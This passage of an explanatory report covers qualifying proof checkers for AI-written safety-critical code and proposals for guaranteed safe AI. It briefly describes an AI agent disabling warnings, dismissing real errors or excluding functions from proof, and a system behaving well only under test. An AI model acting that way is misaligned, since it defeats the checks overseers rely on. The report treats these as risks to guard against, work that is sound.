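Developers can instead leave the model unqualified and qualify the program that checks its code. If a proof tool rejects every function that violates its contract, a poor model wastes time but can't get such a function into the product. Under the aviation rules, developers then qualify a checker at TQL-4 or TQL-5 instead of a generator at TQL-1. Under the car standard, the proof raises confidence that errors will be detected, so the model may reach TCL1.

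DO-330 anticipated this arrangement, though not language models. Pothon describes four questions it raises when a qualified tool checks the output of an unqualified one:

- **Does the checker cover every objective for that output?** A proof of the elevator contract doesn't show that the code meets its deadline or follows the company's coding standard, so engineers need other checks for those.
- **Does the checker run in the configuration that engineers qualified?** A different setting may turn off part of the analysis.
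- **Could one mistake affect both tools?** Separate teams, separate development processes and different technical approaches all reduce this risk, while shared software libraries increase it.
- **Could the unqualified tool interfere with the checker?** A conventional generator writes its file and stops. An AI agent that can edit the whole project might switch off a warning, mark a real error as a false alarm or exclude a function from the proof.

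NVIDIA's published process for SPARK shows how a company can control the checker's settings. *Requirements Concerning Tool Switches* lists the options that engineers must and must not use with GNATprove, SPARK's proof tool. *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* links the tool's assumptions to the process steps that justify them. For example, engineers have to review the boundary where SPARK code meets code outside the proof. These precautions make sense for human programmers and matter more for an agent that tries hundreds of ways to make a proof succeed.

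AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools, now sells GNAT Foundry, a product that combines AI code generation with SPARK proof. The company presents it in *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, a blog post from 26 November 2026. In a separate experiment, AdaCore had an AI agent translate part of OpenUxAS, an open-source system for uncrewed aircraft, from C++ into SPARK. The translation worked, but the automatic proof made little progress. OpenUxAS also lacks rigorous requirements, so even a complete proof could have shown little about whether the code does what it should.

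### When one model writes the specification, code and tests

The argument for relying on the checker fails when the model makes the same mistake in the contract, the code and the tests. In the braking monitor example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop, given a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s². If the sensor reports speed in metres per second but the model assumes kilometres per hour, the contract and code it writes both convert the 20 to 5.6 m/s, and its tests expect a stopping distance of 5.9 m.

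The proof succeeds and every test passes, but on the road the backup takes control 5.9 m from the obstacle, and the car hits it at full speed before the brakes act. The proof tool works correctly but has no information about the sensor.

This is a common-cause failure like the kind described in DO-330, but it affects the generator and the specification instead of the generator and the checker. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misreads one requirement in 100. Even with a perfect proof tool, about ten functions in 1,000 would pass the proof and still be wrong. If a human reviewer caught nine out of ten misreadings, about one wrong function would remain.

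A second session with the same model, or even a different company's model, would be a weak substitute for that reviewer, because language models' errors tend to be correlated.

*Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a framework in which fine-tuned language models write both the high-level requirements, in natural language, and the detailed requirements, as models. DO-178C doesn't prohibit this, but someone still has to check the high-level requirements against what the aircraft needs, and the detailed requirements against the high-level ones. At level A, that has to be someone other than the author.

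Tests need similar protection. A programmer in the forum thread *Do you use Artificial Intelligence for Ada coding?* describes a pipeline in which the specification comes first and the compiler, not a language model, judges the code. The generated code has to conform to the specification and tests, and the model may not rewrite the tests to fit bad code. That rule would not have caught the error in the braking monitor, whose tests were wrong from the start, but a test on a real car with a known speed would have.

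### What regulators and industry have settled so far

In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA applied the same choice to AI tools in general. If a team fully and independently verifies an AI tool's output, the tool may not need qualification. If the team relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention generated code specifically, and it doesn't define "independently", the word that matters most when one model does several jobs.

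More detailed European guidance may follow, as Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a work item for 2024 to 2027. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation blog, EASA's NPA 2025-07 excludes AI verification tools whose work no human independently checks. If that summary is accurate, a team couldn't use the proposed rules to justify an AI reviewer as the only check on a specification. The exclusion wouldn't affect a conventional proof checker, which isn't an AI tool.

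For general industry, the draft of ISO/IEC 22440 includes an annex on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling*, slides from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. The draft builds on a technical report, ISO/IEC (2024), which covers AI used to "design and develop" safety functions. BSI lists AI used to "design, develop and verify" them in the scope of the new series. The addition matters because an AI verifier that misses an error can be as dangerous as a generator that makes one. The annex is still a draft, so companies have to classify their tools under existing standards for now.

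In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) describe in detail their AI tool at NVIDIA, which reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. The tool looks for requirements that are incorrect, incomplete, inconsistent or badly broken down, but it can't edit them. Di Miscio and Saracino divide its work into eight phases, only one of which depends mainly on a language model. Engineers can check most of the others with conventional software.

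Di Miscio and Saracino classify the tool as TI2, because it could hide an error by failing to report it, and as TD1, because human reviewers and later development work should catch what it misses. They therefore expect it to get TCL1, which means it wouldn't need qualification. They also give it an AI risk rating, "AI-TU1", which isn't part of ISO 26262. The tool's findings can support a claim that the requirements are good, but can't be the only evidence for it.

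The TD1 grade depends on people continuing to read the requirements the tool approves. Di Miscio and Saracino recognise the danger of complacency and tune the tool to raise false alarms rather than miss errors. But they also say that reviewing everything by hand would take tens of thousands of engineering days, because thousands of documents make tens of millions of pairs to compare. The tool can only help with pairs that nobody would otherwise have read, but its approval could lead a tired reviewer to skim the others, making the process weaker than the classification assumes.

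NVIDIA plans to use AI first as a reviewer and only later to generate requirements or other documents, subject to fixed checks. This order limits the damage a model can do directly. The argument for it is weaker for code with a good contract, where a proof tool offers a stronger check than an AI reviewer.

US regulators have said less about AI-generated physical designs. *BWB and AI* (2026), an article on blended-wing aircraft by the consultancy JDA Solutions, finds no FAA rule or advisory circular on AI-based aircraft design. JDA expects the FAA to hold AI-generated designs to the existing safety and validation requirements, like any other design. This is one consultancy's opinion, but it fits how engineers usually work, since they simulate and test physical parts regardless of who designed them.

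### Acceptance requirements for one generated function

Suppose an unqualified AI model writes the elevator function in SPARK for a level A flight control. The team wants to use the contract given earlier and rely on GNATprove to check the code. A workable set of acceptance requirements combines existing rules with some that follow from the particular weaknesses of AI tools:

| Requirement | From existing standards | Inferred for AI-written code |
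|---|---|---|
| Reviewed specification | Someone other than the author checks the contract against the aircraft's requirements (DO-178C) | The reviewer is a person and tries both right and wrong results on the contract. The model can't edit it afterwards. |
| Qualified checker | GNATprove reaches TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the proof also replaces other checks (DO-330) | The model can't change the checker, its settings or the list of accepted warnings. |
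| Recorded assumptions | Engineers justify every assumption behind the proof (DO-333) | Each assumption has a named person and a check outside the proof. |
| Traceability | Links connect requirements, code and tests in both directions (DO-178C) | The team records what the AI wrote, with the model version and prompt. |
| Frozen versions | The team identifies and stores the code, contract, tests, compiler and checker (DO-178C) | The team doesn't need to keep the AI model itself, because it builds the product from the stored code. |
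| Tests on the target hardware | Some tests run on the aircraft's processor (DO-178C and DO-333) | Someone works out the expected results from the requirement without seeing the generated code. |
| Re-verification after change | An impact analysis determines which checks to repeat (DO-178C) | The whole proof runs again after any change to the code or contract. |

Most of the extra effort goes into the specification and the assumptions. The contract assumes, for instance, that the current angle is between −25,000 and 25,000 thousandths of a degree. This is always true if the angle starts at zero and the aircraft stores only the function's results, because the contract keeps every result within the same range. But another part of the program could overwrite the stored angle. GNATprove checks the assumption at every call if the calling code is also in SPARK, but an engineer has to review the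 assumption if that code is in C.

SPARK can also turn contracts into checks that run during testing, as Embedded Computing Design's *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* points out. A test of the complete flight-control program would then stop if any caller supplied an angle outside the permitted range. Such tests wouldn't cover every case, but they would check the assumption on the real processor.

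In a useful hardware test, the starting angle is 20,000 and the requested change is 15,000. The function should return 25,000, and the elevators should move to 25 degrees. It is important to measure the elevators themselves, because a mistake about units could move them to 2.5 degrees while every number in the software looked right. The team also has to measure how long the function takes, which the contract doesn't cover.

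Even software with a complete proof may need further protection. EASA's guidance recommends that developers of level A and B software consider run-time protection, because static analysis alone may not be enough. For the elevators, this could be a separate limiter in their drive electronics. It would still block a command beyond 25 degrees if a memory fault corrupted the correct result after the function returned it.

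EASA's guidance on impact analysis covers changes to requirements, processors and tools, including new tool versions. For this function, the analysis might reach the following conclusions, which are inferences from the rules above:

| Change | Review the contract again? | Run the proof again? | Repeat the hardware tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The limit becomes 20 degrees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model rewrites the code under the same contract | No | Yes | Yes |
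| A new compiler or processor | No | Only if it affects the proof's assumptions | Yes |
| A new version of GNATprove | No | Yes, after checking its qualification | No |
| A new version of the AI model | No | No | No |

A new AI model doesn't alter the approved code, so the team has no work to do until it uses the model to change something. If the team relied on a qualified model instead of a qualified checker, it would have to assess each new version of the model before use.

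## Proposals to require proof, and the objections

Current safety standards let manufacturers choose between proof and other evidence. Some researchers want to require a mathematical guarantee before anyone can release an AI system that could do great harm. Critics object that engineers can't model the physical world well enough and that a proof can make people trust a system too much. A legal requirement might also keep useful products off the market or encourage developers to prove trivial theorems.

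### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed proposal, covering both ordinary safety-critical products and future AI systems more capable than people. Developers would have to provide evidence strong enough to justify high confidence that any system above some threshold of risk or capability is safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't guarantee that an AI system is safe. Testers may miss dangerous inputs, conditions change after release, and a capable system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

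Their approach adds three parts to the AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the system against both and produces a certificate that others can audit. For the braking monitor described earlier, the world model would cover the brakes, the sensor's error and the obstacle's movements. The specification would require the car to stop before reaching the obstacle, and the certificate would contain the stopping-distance argument.

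The certificate can give a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation, instead of ruling out harm completely. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow developers to build the AI by any method, so a network that nobody can interpret still qualifies if the verifier can show that its outputs are safe.

They grade each part on its own scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked:

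| Part | A weak version | A stronger version | Close to the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system | 3: handwritten formal rules for a few limited properties | 6: handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
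| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

Level 5 for the world model means having no model, because the property holds in every possible world. The contract for the elevator function comes close to this, since it limits the command to 25 degrees whatever the aircraft does, but a claim that the aircraft won't stall needs a model of the air and the wings. A level 7 specification would capture everything people want in every context, and nobody knows how to write one. For the verifier, only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees.

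A high grade on one scale doesn't make up for a low grade on another. For example, the proofs in the competition benchmark with an image generator are roughly level 9 but rest on a level 1 world model.

The paper's examples vary widely in how close they are to practice. For an AI system that translates C into Rust, the specification requires both programs to behave the same and the new one to avoid certain security flaws. For a self-driving car, it is a prioritized list of rules, with a smaller set that a backup system maintains when the car leaves its planned conditions. For an AI doctor, it is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, which no verifier could use until someone had defined the correct diagnosis for every patient.

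### Provably safe systems and verified AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that building AI that provably satisfies human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They expect this to become feasible soon because AI will write the proofs and help people understand what neural networks have learned.

This claim depends largely on what "guarantees" means. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, other methods cannot provide one by definition, but they may still make a system safe.

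Tegmark and Omohundro want proof to extend down to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of chips. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the plan as a hierarchy in which engineers would first prove properties of simple sensors, memory and processors, then combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on the earlier ones. Some parts would erase their secret keys if tampered with. Engineers could also extract the method that a neural network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and verify the code. That might work for a small controller, but for a pedestrian detector, engineers would still have no definition of a pedestrian to verify the code against.

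The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues propose a less ambitious programme for verified AI, with 15 principles that address five problems: describing a system's surroundings, writing specifications, describing the learned parts, making proof tools fast enough, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

One of the main ideas is to specify the whole system first, then work out what each part must do. In the braking example, the vision network must report every obstacle by the time it is 50 m away, but for braking the network doesn't have to distinguish a pedestrian from a post. This requirement is much easier to state than a definition of "pedestrian", although engineers still have to test whether the network meets it.

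Seshia and colleagues also want tools that find the weakest assumptions under which the system stays safe. A monitor can then check those assumptions while the system runs and switch to a backup when one fails. This works only for assumptions the monitor can measure, and the monitor may need sensors that the main system doesn't use.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme to test these ideas. Dalrymple was its first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann describes the original plan, from early 2024, for researchers to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. These demonstrations were meant to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes before it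 takes effect in the real world.

ARIA changed much of this plan within two years. In November 2025, it stopped the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would probably soon do what the specialised ones were meant to do, and that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants. The £18 million set aside for this work went to proof tools instead.

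ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption that proved false. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme began partly to build support for a requirement, but it now aims mainly to make society more resilient, whether or not governments adopt one.

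Its main product will be an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and check formal models. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once had their own wires now run over the internet. In 2026, ARIA invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them. The US defence programme HACMS is a precedent. Ammann reports that its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of which was a crewed helicopter.

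ARIA has fewer results so far on safe control of the physical world. One team studied the supply of medicines, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the supply chain. It identified promising uses for AI and is working with companies to build and test them. This is useful groundwork, but it hasn't yet shown that a guarantee holds in daily operation. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

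AI safety specialists don't all put theoretical work first. *Expert Survey* (2025) ranked research areas by multiplying experts' scores for importance and tractability, each out of five. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the ten leading areas involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. Monitoring of AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for tractability, but only nine people rated it, and only four rated the tests for hacking ability. The experts were also judging what to research, not what the law should require, and they answered before AI made proofs much easier to produce.

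### Whether engineers can model the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares guaranteed safe AI with the models that structural engineers use to estimate forces and tolerances in a building. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI go far beyond this use of models, because they hope to derive very strong guarantees from them. Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive such guarantees.

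Omohundro disputes this in the discussion of Dickson's post. He argues that the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models grounded in experiments and those laws. He also points out that engineers can design new systems so that a proof is possible, as programmers already do, instead of having to verify whatever already exists.

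Other participants reply that knowing the laws is very different from being able to calculate with them. Engineers use different approximations for friction, fluids and optical fibres, and often rely on measurements to connect one level of description to the next. One participant argues that a physicist who knew only the basic laws couldn't predict in detail how water freezes under pressure.

The dispute about fundamental physics matters little for most products. A complete theory of particles wouldn't reveal a pore in the aluminium bar described earlier. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a similar point, that physics can't settle whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

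They have three replies to the wider objection that the world is too complex. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a proof covers n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is honest, but it can make the guarantee very weak. A controller that updates ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability that the system meets its specification for that hour is only about 96.5%. The aviation target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would require an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Confirming that by observation alone would take about 3 billion hours without a single model error, which is as long as the test that the proof was supposed to replace. Not every model error causes harm, so the system may be much safer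 than the formula guarantees.

Their second reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a system can succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes, as a driver does in traffic, without a model that could support a proof about what will happen in the next hour. Even if it has such a model, people may be unable to read or audit it.

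The third reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires people to write them down. This is a good argument for having a model but a weaker one for requiring proof, since an assumption can be written down clearly and still be false.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that machines learn models that tools can analyse formally, and refine those models during use. It cites research in which the error of such a simplified model could be measured. Measuring the error would help determine ε, though the error may differ under other conditions.

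### Conservative models and narrow properties

Engineers can prove safety for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do. But a wide enough range can make the machine useless. Suppose a car has to allow for anyone on the pavement walking into its path from 1 m away at 1.5 m/s. It must be able to stop in two-thirds of a second. With the half-second delay and 5 m/s² braking used earlier, its speed could never exceed 0.83 m/s, or 3 km/h.

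The car can go faster if the model assumes that pedestrians usually look before stepping into the road, but the guarantee then depends on how often they do. Seshia and colleagues recommend using probabilities where engineers can estimate them reliably and ranges of possible behaviour elsewhere. This avoids many false alarms, but the engineers have to justify each estimate.

Another way to make proof practical is to prove narrower properties. One participant in the discussion of Dickson's post points out that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving that the same program will never harm any other system is far harder. It might send ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database server. To rule that out, the proof would need a model of every system the program could reach.

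Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building machines that provably can't make the DNA of certain pathogens. This is a realistic property to prove because engineers can compare each order with a list of prohibited sequences, but the proof wouldn't show that a sequence missing from the list is harmless.

Omohundro says his own aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI, so that software has no security holes and hardware doesn't leak secrets. Trusted systems could also accept a design from an untrusted AI if it came with a proof they could check, much as in proof-carrying code. Another participant objects that a hostile AI could avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own. Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem, and his long-term design requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure. That would need political agreement as well as proofs, and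 ARIA's experience suggests such agreement is hard to get.

### Whether proof gives false confidence

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about proof but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". Anyone can confirm a bug report by following it and seeing the failure. A machine can check a proof, but people still have to review the trusted base, and a mistake in that base can undermine the proof's claim about every possible input.

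Keles thinks reputation used to provide some protection. When verifying a program took years, researchers had good reason to choose properties worth proving, and other experts examined the result closely. He suggests AI may have increased the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold. That figure is a guess, but reviewers can't give each new proof the attention seL4 received.

His remedy is for developers to state which properties of the program they proved and to list the proof's assumptions. The label on the elevator function might read, "GNATprove showed that every command stays within 25 degrees, assuming a correct compiler and a starting angle within the limits. The proof doesn't cover response time." This wording is less impressive than "formally verified" but much more useful to an assessor.

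Ammann raises a related problem with proofs that pass between organisations. A regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the product on sale and not to another version. A company may also want to keep its design secret, so the programme is looking for certificates that outsiders can check without seeing private details.

A certificate can also become misleading after approval, because people find new attacks and use products in new ways. The US standards institute NIST (2026) describes a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A manufacturer would therefore need to keep checking a proof's assumptions as long as the product is in use.

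### What a legal requirement would change

Several advocates want formal verification to be required. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* proposes an architecture that would "allow and require" AI to provide verifiable output. Omohundro believes that makers of self-driving cars will need to supply machine-checkable certificates. He wants these to cover dangers beyond a single crash, such as an attacker taking control of many cars and blocking the roads.

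A strict rule would forgo the benefits of the products it delays. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have had about 54 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. A rule that required proof of correct vision would have kept those cars off the road, because nobody can write a specification for correct vision. But this safety record did not exist when the cars first drove without a human driver. The argument against the rule is much weaker for a new system whose failures could kill hundreds of people before anyone has useful statistics.

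Easier proofs weaken the objection about delay, but only where the proof is the work that remains. Anthropic argues that verification has become practical for much more software, and that it is needed more because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. Neither point helps a company that doesn't know what to prove about the neural network that processes its camera images.

A mandate could also encourage developers to prove trivial theorems. If a law requires "a formal proof" without naming the property to be proved, the easiest way to comply is to pick a simple one. A carmaker could prove that its braking command always lies between 0% and 100%, which is true even of a program that never brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to maximise it.

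The best response is for the regulator to specify the property and the conditions it has to cover, and for someone other than the manufacturer to review the model. Assessors could also use mutation testing to expose weak properties. Few regulators have the expertise for all this, so enforcing such a rule could cost much more than it first appears.

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, proposes a milder approach. Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants public, standardised testing tools with formal reasoning checks built in. Common tools would make results easier to compare and let developers use proof alongside tests. They would be less useful for an unusual product whose main hazard isn't covered by the standard tests.

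### Three possible rules

A mandate could take at least three forms, and the choice affects which products could reach the market:

| Rule | What it would admit | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for every component | Code with a full contract, and small networks that satisfy agreed properties | Camera networks, language models and any other part without a usable specification |
| Proof only where a specification exists | The same parts, plus camera networks with other evidence | Parts that break their specification or whose developers can't complete the proof |
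| Proof of the guard around an unproved component | Almost any AI model, if a proved monitor and backup can keep the system safe | Systems with no safe fallback, or whose dangerous outputs a monitor can't recognise |

The effect of requiring proof for every component would depend on what had to be proved. If regulators demanded proof of correct behaviour, the rule would shut out most modern AI and, read literally, tyres and metal brackets too. If the rule didn't specify what to prove, it might exclude almost nothing. A manufacturer could prove that changing a single pixel of one photograph doesn't alter a pedestrian detector's answer, even if the detector regularly misses pedestrians. Some small networks would also fail a stricter rule, as the counterexamples for ACAS Xu show.

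Requiring proof only for parts that have a specification avoids demanding the impossible. The elevator function would need a proof, and the camera network would need tests and other evidence. But the rule would give developers a reason not to write specifications. OpenUxAS, the drone software that AdaCore tried to translate, lacks rigorous requirements and would be exempt, although people could write requirements for much of it. Regulators would have to distinguish a specification that nobody has written from one that nobody knows how to write. They could also name properties that all safety-critical code must have, such as freedom from run-time errors.

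Requiring proof of the guard builds on run-time assurance, which aircraft developers already use voluntarily. Under this rule, a car could use any vision network if its lidar monitor and brakes were proved to meet their requirements. Ammann describes systems in which the combined behaviour of a main controller, a monitor and a backup is certified. INL's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026), from a US national laboratory, presents formal methods as a possible way to guarantee boundaries around unpredictable AI in critical infrastructure.

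Some products have no guard of this kind. Suppose an AI model sets the rate of an infusion pump, and a small proved program keeps the rate within a limit set by a doctor. The guard prevents one kind of overdose, but the AI can still give too little of a drug the patient needs, and stopping the pump may also be dangerous. No simple limit on a diagnostic tool's output would catch a report that misses a patient's cancer. A regulator would have to require other evidence for these products or keep them off the market.
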